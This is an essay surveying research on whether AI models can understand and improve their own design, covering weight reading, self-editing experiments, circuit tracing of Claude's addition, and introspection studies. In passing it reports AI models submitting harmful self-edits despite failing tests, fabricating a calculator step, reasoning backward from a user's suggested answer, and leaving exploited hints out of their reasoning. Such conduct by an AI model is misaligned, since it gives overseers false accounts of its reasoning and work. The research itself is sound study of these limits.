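# Whether an AI system would understand its own design well enough to improve it

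## The assumption of self-knowledge, and what an AI's design consists of

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves the means of producing AI systems, and the improved system then does the same. Many forecasts of very fast AI progress depend on this loop. Most of them also assume that a capable enough AI would know how it works, or could find out by looking, well enough to improve its design. The assumption is natural because, although people cannot inspect their own neurons, a computer program consists of files that anyone with access can open.

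Whether the assumption holds for today's systems depends on what an AI's design consists of and what a system needs to know about that design to improve it.

### Good's argument and the seed AI

The mathematician Irving John Good (1959) made an early version of the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He expected an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to put to work designing a better one. Later writers mostly quote the fuller version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

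Good's machine designs its successor just as human engineers designed the machine, and none of those steps involves self-inspection. If the engineers managed with a partial understanding of what they were building, so could the machine. Good expected their understanding to be partial. He thought that designers would first have to learn more about the human brain or human thought, but he predicted a machine made of vast artificial neural circuitry, with behaviour only "partly explicable" by his theory. It would learn from reinforcement, rather as a child does. Its builders might not need to understand meaning in detail, because the network would largely handle it, and they would find the right settings by successive approximation. This description from 1965 roughly matches how AI companies now work.

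Others proposed that the machine would also have a model of itself. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of the field, wrote in 1966 of a machine that improves "both itself and its model of itself" (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later made self-understanding a design goal in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed from the start to understand and modify itself. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site for the topic, defines the term more narrowly as an AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human help.

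Yudkowsky listed introspection among the likely advantages of an AI. People can introspect on their thoughts but not on single neurons or the formation of a memory, whereas a program could have access to every level of its own workings, and its makers might even give it a sense for code comparable to human vision. He expected a weak seed AI to begin with small parts of itself for which the programmers had supplied clear measures of performance. At the lowest stage of understanding, it could only rewrite code so that the same algorithm ran faster. Later it would grasp what a piece of code was for, and later still it would connect a measure of usefulness with a particular algorithm, so that it could invent and test alternatives. At the highest stage, it could trace each step from a theory of intelligence down to its own source code and stored data.

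He argued that this was possible by comparing the AI with its programmers. If people can write an AI and improve it until it matches a person, then human ability is enough to improve that code, and an AI of human ability could improve it too. This inference is good for anything that people wrote, but it is much weaker for neural networks, because nobody wrote their working parts. An earlier version of the LessWrong entry acknowledged that such architectures might find self-modification much harder.

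### What a neural network is, and the five parts of a design

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained small networks to play Atari video games. Each network takes in 128 numbers, the contents of the console's memory. In the first layer, each of 64 units multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A second layer of 64 units does the same to the results of the first. Then 18 output units each produce the score for one possible joystick action, and the network takes the action with the highest score. Each network has (128 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 18 + 18) = 13,586 weights, counting the constants. The results passed between layers are called activations, and they last only while the network processes one input.

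A language model is a network of the same general kind with billions of weights. Its input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a score for every token that might come next. Training begins with random weights. The training software runs the model on a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that followed, and calculates which way a small change to each weight would have reduced the error. It then moves all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process on the next stretch. After trillions of tokens the model predicts text well, and its developers train it further on smaller sets of examples (fine-tuning) and on tasks where a grader rewards good answers. Nobody chooses the value of any individual weight. *WeightCode* (2026) starts from the contrast between ordinary software, which a programmer extends by adding instructions,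 and a network, whose learned computations are spread across its weights.

An AI system in use therefore has five parts with quite different origins: the weights, the architecture, the training algorithm, the training data and the harness. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, which specifies how many layers and units there are and what connects to what. The training algorithm is the procedure that sets the weights from the training data. The harness is the ordinary code around the model, which supplies tools, memory and some way of searching for solutions.

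| Part | Who or what produced it | Form | What a deployed model can see of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The training run | Files holding billions of numbers | Nothing, unless someone supplies the files and a tool to open them |
| Architecture | Researchers and engineers | Code and a list of settings | Whatever its training text or prompt happens to mention |
| Training algorithm | Researchers and engineers | Code and a list of settings | The same, unless it works as an agent inside the developer's code |
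| Training data | Mostly people writing for other purposes, partly other models | Trillions of tokens of text, with images and other material | No files, though it can recall some of the content |
| Harness | Engineers, in some projects models | Code, and instructions in plain language | The instructions in its prompt, and the code if it has access to the files |

A model in a chat receives only tokens as input. Its weights process those tokens but are not included in them. The model can therefore describe its own architecture only from its training text, most of which people wrote before the model existed, or from instructions that the developer added. There is also little public information about many leading models. When Raschka, who writes a magazine on machine learning, discussed the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, his material consisted of rumours and related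 research papers, so a later model trained on such articles will learn the rumours too.

Access is easy to grant, though. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) loaded the weights of an openly available 27-billion-weight model into a Python session and let the same model work on them. A company could do this with any of its own models. It could also give the model access to its training code. Yudkowsky's inference still holds for that code, since people wrote the architecture, the training algorithm and most harnesses in a form that other people can read.

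### Four abilities

"Knowing how something works" can mean at least four abilities: describing it, predicting what it will do, explaining why, and improving it. Bread going stale shows how someone can have one of these without the others. A list giving the position of every molecule in a loaf would describe it completely. Someone who buys the same loaf every Monday can predict, without such a list, that it will be dry by Thursday. A food chemist can explain that the crumb turns firm because the starch slowly crystallises again after baking. A baker who tries butter in the dough and notices that the bread stays soft for longer has improved it, perhaps without ever having heard of starch crystals.

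A baker who wants better bread changes the recipe and bakes a new loaf rather than rearranging the molecules of an old one. In a language model, the weights correspond to the loaf, and the architecture, training algorithm and data correspond to the recipe. An AI trying to improve AI could therefore edit the weights of a finished model or change how the next one is made.

The developer of a finished model has a complete description of it on disk. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights and architecture together fully specify what a network will do on any input. The harness adds some randomness and some outside information, but it is readable code. No biologist has such a complete description of a brain. The remaining question is how far this description helps anyone predict, explain and improve what the model does.

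### What reading the weights would involve

A model that tried to read its own weights as text would need several tokens for each weight. Kundu measured 4.63 tokens per weight on one of the Atari networks when the weights were written to three decimal places, and 2.63 when they were written as whole numbers of thousandths. At about four tokens per weight, a model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, would have to read about 32 billion tokens.

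8,000,000,000 weights × 4 tokens = 32,000,000,000 tokens

A context window is the amount of text a model can process at one time. If the window holds a million tokens, the weights fill 32,000 windows. At the $4 per million tokens that Kundu paid for input to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reading the weights once would cost $128,000. In the more compact format, the weights fill about 21,000 windows.

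Interpreting the weights is harder than reading through all of them. A reader with an unlimited context window might find that weight number five billion is 0.013, which means that one unit's activation is multiplied by 0.013 before it is added to the sum in another unit. Neither unit has a name, and many units respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Whether the weight matters depends on how active the first unit is for a given input, what the thousands of other terms in the sum add up to, and what later layers do with the total. To learn what the network does with a single token, the reader would have to carry out roughly 8 billion multiplications. This would predict the output for that one input, which running the model does faster. An explanation would have to be much shorter than the calculation and cover many cases. It might say, for example, that a certain group of weights copies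 a name from earlier in the sentence, but the list doesn't mark which weights belong to such a group.

Researchers have tested how much an AI can learn about small networks by reading their weights. In 2026 Takehi and colleagues at MIT printed out the weights of several networks and gave them to GPT-6 Astra, which named the game that each of four game-playing networks had learned. Kundu repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and added controls, including ten untrained networks, all of which Claude recognised as untrained. Claude identified three of four Atari games, and was right in 14 of 20 attempts. It also did well on three small language models with about 7 million weights each, which it could analyse with Python: in all 15 runs its answer included the component that copies earlier text. But when Kundu asked what language the models had learned from, Claude answered English all 15 times,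 although one model had trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. Kundu concludes that Claude can read structure it recognises or could construct itself, and otherwise gives the answer that is typical of such networks.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), from another group, reaches a similar conclusion about reading weights without tools, describing it as "local arithmetic plus priors". Reading seems to get harder even when networks are still small. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that GPT-6 Astra without tools read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse at 3,457. An 8-billion-weight model is more than two million times larger than a network of 3,457 weights.

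A model with tools can still study its weights as human interpretability researchers do, by running the network, recording its activations, and changing something to see the effect. Training also affects how readable the weights are. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained so that nearly all their weights are zero. In these models, the set of connections responsible for a given task was roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that performed equally well. Ordinary training does not make models this legible, but it seems developers could gain some legibility by training for it.

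### Can a program contain its own description?

Two general arguments would settle the matter without any experiments, one in favour of self-knowledge and one against.

One mathematical result favours the assumption of self-knowledge. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can compute with its own full text, even though a full description of a program, stored inside the program, would seem to need a description of the description, and so on without end. Let Q be any computable procedure with two inputs, the text of a program x and some other data y. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program p such that, for every y, running p on y gives the same result as Q(p, y). So whatever a procedure can do with the text of a program, some program does with its own text. For example, if Q returns x, then p prints its own text. Programmers call such a program a quine.

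The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as an instruction and as material. It works in English too:

*Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with the same line. The regress never starts, because the quoted part contains only half of the line and the reader rebuilds the rest from it by following the instruction.

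So a program can have a complete description of itself. A quine has one but can only print it. The theorem also doesn't give a trained network access to its weights, which someone can arrange more simply by copying a file. Working out a program's behaviour from its text is a separate problem. Rice's theorem, from 1951, shows that no general procedure can decide from an arbitrary program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Yampolskiy counts this among the obstacles to self-improvement by searching through all possible programs, but grants that it matters less for programs that someone designed with a purpose.

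Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would bridge the gap with proofs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a machine that searches for changes to itself and adopts one only after proving that it will raise the machine's expected future reward. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, observe that recent systems have replaced the proof with a test, in which they make a change, measure the result, and keep the change if the score rises. A test requires far less of the improver than a proof does, but it also guarantees far less.

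### Must a mind be more complex than itself to understand itself?

The argument against self-knowledge is that whatever understands a system must be more complex than the system, and nothing is more complex than itself. In Yampolskiy's careful version, a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and perhaps the same is true of every system. A system also grows more complicated as it grows more capable, so it might even lose an understanding it once had. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He adds that a system that models itself completely has no memory left for the result.

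The memory objection to complete self-simulation is hard to answer, but it is a weak objection to self-improvement, because improving a part requires a model of that part and some way to check the whole. Human engineers work this way on machines that no single person understands. A program has the further advantage that it can run a copy of itself on another computer and look at the results.

Fan and colleagues tested whether a model could repair a damaged copy of itself. They copied their 27-billion-weight model and overwrote eight rows of a single matrix with strong random noise, after which the copy solved none of the test problems. They then gave the undamaged model the copy, a Python session and a small number of test runs, and told it only that some values were corrupt. Its first guess, a fault in the earliest layers, was wrong, as its tests showed. It then compared the largest weight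 with the typical weight in each of the output matrices. In one matrix, in layer 30, the largest was 1,397 times the median, while no other matrix exceeded about 162 times. The model capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. The copy's accuracy rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged original.

To make this repair, the model needed to know that weights in one matrix usually have similar sizes, but not what that matrix or the other 27 billion weights did. Its diagnosis was not very precise. Accuracy reached 55.0% when the researchers applied only the change to layer 30, so the other 19 changes had done harm. The fault was also easy to find because it had a single cause that stood out once the model measured the right thing. The same model had less to find in its own healthy weights. It withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions in one series, and the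 best of the other three raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points.

A model can improve itself with even less understanding. In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a model with only 0.8 billion weights proposed edits to itself, and a fixed outer program tested each edit on practice questions and kept those that helped. In the best result on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the score rose from 11.8% to 62.2%. The model's explanations for its edits were mostly worthless. It described one successful edit as undoing a mistaken multiplication by −1.9795, but the edit multiplied by that number again. Its explanation for another kept edit was that a chair costs $11, which it had copied from the end of its own answer to a practice question. When the researchers listed the layers in order, 62% of the edits were to the first layer on the list; when they shuffled the list, that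 same layer received 2.9%. On GSM8K, a random search with the same budget did about as well as the model with the shuffled list (32.8% against 31.9%), though on MATH500, a harder set of problems, the random search found no improvement until it had about 70% more attempts.

Kundu's work on the same small model explains much of how such poor understanding could produce such large gains. The model often repeats itself until it runs out of space and never gives an answer. Scaling one set of numbers near the output, which has much the same effect as making its word choice more random, alone raised its score on MATH-500 from 6.7% to over 20%. The edits mostly let the model use ability it already had, and there is no sign that any of them taught it new mathematics. A model without such an obvious fault would have less to gain.

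A more serious objection to working part by part is that the parts of a network may not be separable enough, so a change that looks local can do damage anywhere. When Fan and colleagues had a smaller model, with 9 billion weights, edit itself, it added random noise to some of its weights and submitted the edit despite poor results in its own tests. Its score fell from 47.5% to zero. The system therefore has to rely on tests to catch the damage, and tests can miss it. In Ling and colleagues' runs with the smallest practice batches, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit made the model worse on questions outside the batch. Yampolskiy worries that errors too small to notice will pile up from one generation to the next.

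Zhang and Li guarded against it with a larger test of 500 problems, which the editing model never saw. A 27-billion-weight model wrote edits to itself over five generations, with each edited model becoming the next editor. The gains on that test were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.00 points. On a separate set of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or about seven more problems solved. Gains this small take a lot of testing to distinguish from luck.

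## What Claude says about how it adds two numbers

Reading a model's weights to find out how it does something is slow, and asking the model is much easier. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic could check one such answer because they had already traced the calculation inside the model. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked it for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Children learn this method at school, but the network had used a different one.

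### Two routes to 95

The calculation ran along two routes side by side. Each consisted of features, which are directions in a network's activations that respond to a recognisable kind of input. On one route, features estimated the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 fed into another for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and this one fed into a feature for sums near 92. The other route dealt only with last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 fed into a feature for that particular pair of endings, which in turn fed into a feature for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95, and the two routes together gave 95 the highest score. (A more detailed diagram splits the size estimate into a rough one and a finer one.)

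Claude's account was right that the network combined the 6 and the 9. But the traced routes contain no carrying step, and the tens digit came from the size estimate. The wording of the question doesn't explain the mismatch, because the researchers traced the 95 in both the conversation and the bare sum and found the same features.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that did not ask for a sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36), and the feature helped the model predict that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The model therefore has a reusable mechanism for this step, which it did not mention when it explained how it adds.

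### How the researchers traced the calculation

Single units respond to a mix of things, so the team built a *replacement model*. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A language model like Claude has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of units that process the information at each token. The team trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the unit layers using many features, with a penalty for activating many at once, which favours features that respond to something narrow. The version for Claude had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

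The researchers then named features by looking at what activated them. For addition, they could do this thoroughly by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting which ones activated each feature.

A replacement model only approximates the original. The team's best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases, which excluded the easiest tokens and those the original got wrong. To study a particular prompt, the team therefore copied the original's attention patterns and added correction terms that made up the difference at every layer. The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly for that prompt, but nobody can interpret the correction terms.

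An *attribution graph* is a map of this corrected calculation for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the correction terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct connections between them. The arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total input, so the graph shows how much each earlier feature contributed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers group the remaining features by hand.

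The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the team reversed the activations of one group of features at a time in Claude itself. Reversing the "ends in 6" features left the size estimate mostly intact, and Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. The graph seems to be right in outline but to miss some of the detail. Across many pairs of features, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The match gets worse over longer stretches of the network because errors build up from layer to layer.

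The addition case is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't show why the model moved information from one token to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a later survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), finds that methods for explaining mechanisms still lag behind what models can do. A model answering a question in a chat doesn't have any of these tools.

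### Why the explanation describes a different method

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition from different examples. When the training text contained a sum, the training algorithm adjusted the weights in whatever way made the right answer more likely. When the text contained someone's explanation of a sum, the algorithm made the words of that explanation more likely, and the people who wrote these explanations were describing their own method of carrying the one. This kind of training never checks whether the explanation matches the network's own calculation.

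People would also be unlikely to write down the network's method. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a unit, which responds when the sum of its inputs is high enough, cannot detect "these two numbers add up to 5" in one step. If it responded to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, it would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. The network instead uses features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, like entries in a printed table.

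A model's explanations can still be correct. For example, researchers can train models to describe their own features. But an explanation that a model learned from human writing is primarily evidence of what people write, and it is evidence about the model only if the model happens to work the way people describe.

### People's reports of their own reasons

When Anthropic introduced the research, it compared Claude to people, who also don't know all the details of how their own brains work. The best-known review of psychological research on this limit is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the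 interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

In another study, students memorised pairs of words and later had to name a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say "Tide"; on average, pairs like this raised the frequency of the target word from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

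Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer questions about what influenced them from general theories about what causes what. They cite an experiment in which one group judged a job applicant from a file and then said how much various facts had influenced them. A second group never saw the file and guessed how much such facts would influence someone. For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, both groups' answers almost perfectly matched the real effects, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98. For how much they liked the applicant, the correlation was −0.31 for those who had read the file, and the second group did no better or worse.

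A correct report is therefore not enough to show self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson's stricter criterion requires people's reports to be more accurate than those of observers who know only the general situation. Claude's account of its addition fails this test, and would fail even if Claude really had carried the one, because anyone who learned addition at school could have guessed it.

The 1977 findings leave open whether people sometimes meet the criterion, because Nisbett and Wilson mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Morris, Carlson and colleagues looked at more ordinary decisions in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Their participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported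 weights and the weights that best fitted a person's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people who saw all the same choices, and were paid for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately. About half of the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower when they were excluded.

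People may also know what is in their minds better than they know what caused it. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* notes that Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and feeling. Researchers can test whether a model has similar knowledge by adding a concept to its activations and asking whether it notices anything, but Claude's explanation of how it added the two numbers was a claim about causes.

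### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its explanation after the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This is more promising because the model uses the text it has already written as input for what comes next, so the written reasoning can become part of the calculation.

Claude's written steps sometimes match its internal computation. When Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku work through a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it did compute the square root of 64. But Haiku couldn't compute the cosine of 23,423 for another problem. In one attempt, it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have. In another, the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine,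 in what looked like ordinary working. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the supposed cosine changed to fit.

Tracing every answer like this would take too long, so researchers usually plant a hint instead. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and its reasoning ought to mention the hint. Anthropic ran the best-known study of this kind in 2025, with six types of hint and questions from two standard tests of knowledge. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites the study as finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When further training led models to exploit such hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

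Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using the same six types of hint on 498 questions. Over 41,832 runs, the rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, and it depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. These figures are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. By a simple keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their answers in only 28.6%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, although a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

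Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a missing hint may only make an explanation incomplete. Any readable account of billions of operations has to leave things out. In their tests on small models, the unmentioned hints affected the answers partly through the written reasoning. Some of the omissions were also due to chance. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts at a question. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, so incompleteness probably doesn't account for every omission. Whatever the reason, an explanation that leaves out the hint is not much use to someone who wants to fix a model that relies on hints.

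### Explanations that help to predict a model

Hints also work less well as a test on newer models, which fall for them less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. They ask whether its explanation helps an observer to predict what it will do next. A model might judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. The observer, which is another model, then sees a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, and predicts the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

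gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics, with five models as observers. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%.

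They also applied something close to Nisbett and Wilson's criterion, by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Part of this advantage could come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which other models don't have access to. But the Gemma 3 models, which write no such reasoning, also had an advantage, though the smallest.

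This is evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders have to guess, but the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, which had the largest advantage, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

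An explanation can pass this test without describing a mechanism. A model's report that the patient's age counted heavily helps to predict its next answer, but doesn't show how the network represents age or combines it with anything else. Such a report would be enough for some improvements, since a developer who learns that a model relies too much on age can change the training data without examining the network's internals.

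Claude's explanation would not be enough for other improvements. Its account of carrying the one would let anyone predict its answers to other sums, but so would any correct method of addition. The methods differ in the errors they produce when a step fails. Someone who uses the school method and loses the result of 6 + 9 also loses the carry, so the answer could be anything from 80 to 98. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for 6 and 9 in Claude, its answers spread over a range of only about five, presumably because the size estimate was still working. An engineer who relied on Claude's explanation to repair its addition would start by looking for a carrying step, which the traced routes don't contain.

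## Tests of whether models have privileged access to their own states

Nisbett and Wilson's criterion is that a self-report should be more accurate than an observer's guess. To apply it to a model, researchers also have to decide what the observer may use, because a company can give an outsider every transcript and a great deal of computing power.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the model's internal states than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Researchers call this advantage over outsiders privileged access. The paper imagines an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can now say correctly whether he has a fever, but so could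 anyone else in the room.

The rule was a response to Comșa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). They accept any correct report as introspection if the internal state helped to cause it. Their example also involved a temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token from the network's scores. They asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. With a suitable prompt, it answered correctly at both low and high settings.

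Song and colleagues suspected that Gemini was simply judging the sentence. They repeated the test on four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for a factual sentence in some runs and a "crazy" one in others. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. When each model judged its own sentences and those of the other three, it was no more accurate on its own sentences, and none of the judgments were more accurate than guessing.

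This is enough to reject the example, but it is weak evidence about introspection in general. The software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores, so the network can infer the temperature only from the text.

### Models that predict their own answers

A network does compute its own answers, so they are a fairer subject. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model that would complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say "u" when asked only for the second character of its completion, without writing anything else first. The researchers also asked whether a model would continue a series with an even number, or choose the option that brings in more money.

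In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model, M1, on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour. They fine-tuned a different model, M2, on the same number of questions about M1. Both models then had to predict M1's answers on sets of prompts that neither had trained on. If M1 knew only what the training examples contained, M2 should have done about as well as M1.

Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own answers much more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Even with more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

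Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. A model that had only memorised a record of its behaviour should have kept predicting the old answers.

*Looking Inward* suggests that the model simulates itself, with earlier layers working out "Fuji" and later layers picking out its second letter, "u". The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about the tone of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. Self-simulation would explain this, because a network can't compose a whole review in the single pass that produces one token. Models also showed no advantage in predicting themselves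 on a trait that developers care about, whether a model changes its answer when the user expresses doubt or gives hints. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) offer an explanation of such advantages that doesn't require privileged access. Two models differ in their training data and in much else, so M2 may predict M1 badly just because it is unlike M1. In their tests on grammar, models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, and had no extra advantage in predicting themselves. But if models predict themselves by self-simulation, this may not be much of a rival explanation, since M1 is the model most similar to itself. Self-prediction is also of limited practical use, because an outsider with a copy of M1 can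 run the prompt and read the answer. This takes about as much compute as asking M1 for a prediction, and is far more accurate than 48.5%.

The self-prediction advantage does not seem to depend on fine-tuning. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without fine-tuning them, on four tasks called Introspect-Bench. A model had to predict a particular word in its own answer, predict its choice in an ethical dilemma, work out which of five similar questions had led to its answer, and write clues from which a fresh copy of itself could guess a secret word. Overall, models estimated their own behaviour better than other models estimated it (p = 0.021). This is weaker evidence than Binder and colleagues' margins, partly because nearly every model scored above 90% on the clue-writing task.

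On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2 could give a different answer when it responded directly than when it wrote out its reasoning first. When the researchers asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning, the prediction was closer to the eventual choice than its direct answer was. They looked for the cause in another model, Qwen3-32B, and found that asking for a prediction made one late layer spread its attention more widely over the prompt. They conjecture that this leads to a more careful analysis. If so, GPT-5.2 may have predicted its reasoned answer by analyzing the dilemma a little more carefully, which doesn't require introspection.

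Broader tendencies are harder for models to predict. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, how often they would, for example, give up a correct answer under pressure, lie or cheat on a task. When the models were given only a description of the situations, their estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with their measured behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But the correlation was 0.28 when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' answers about themselves were a still better predictor of a model's behaviour, at 0.35. The most capable models had no more self-knowledge than the small ones. The one consistent effect of the word "you" was to lower the estimates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points.

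Two studies from August 2026 tested whether models can predict or explain specific behaviours of their own. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour from real conversations and edited the prompts to find the causes. Gemma 3 27B misstated which numbers a function called randomNum could return in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their behaviour. The predictions improved, even for kinds of prompts that the models had not trained on, but Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the models used privileged access. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-explanation when Llama and Qwen models explained themselves and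 each other. The explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whose behaviour it was explaining.

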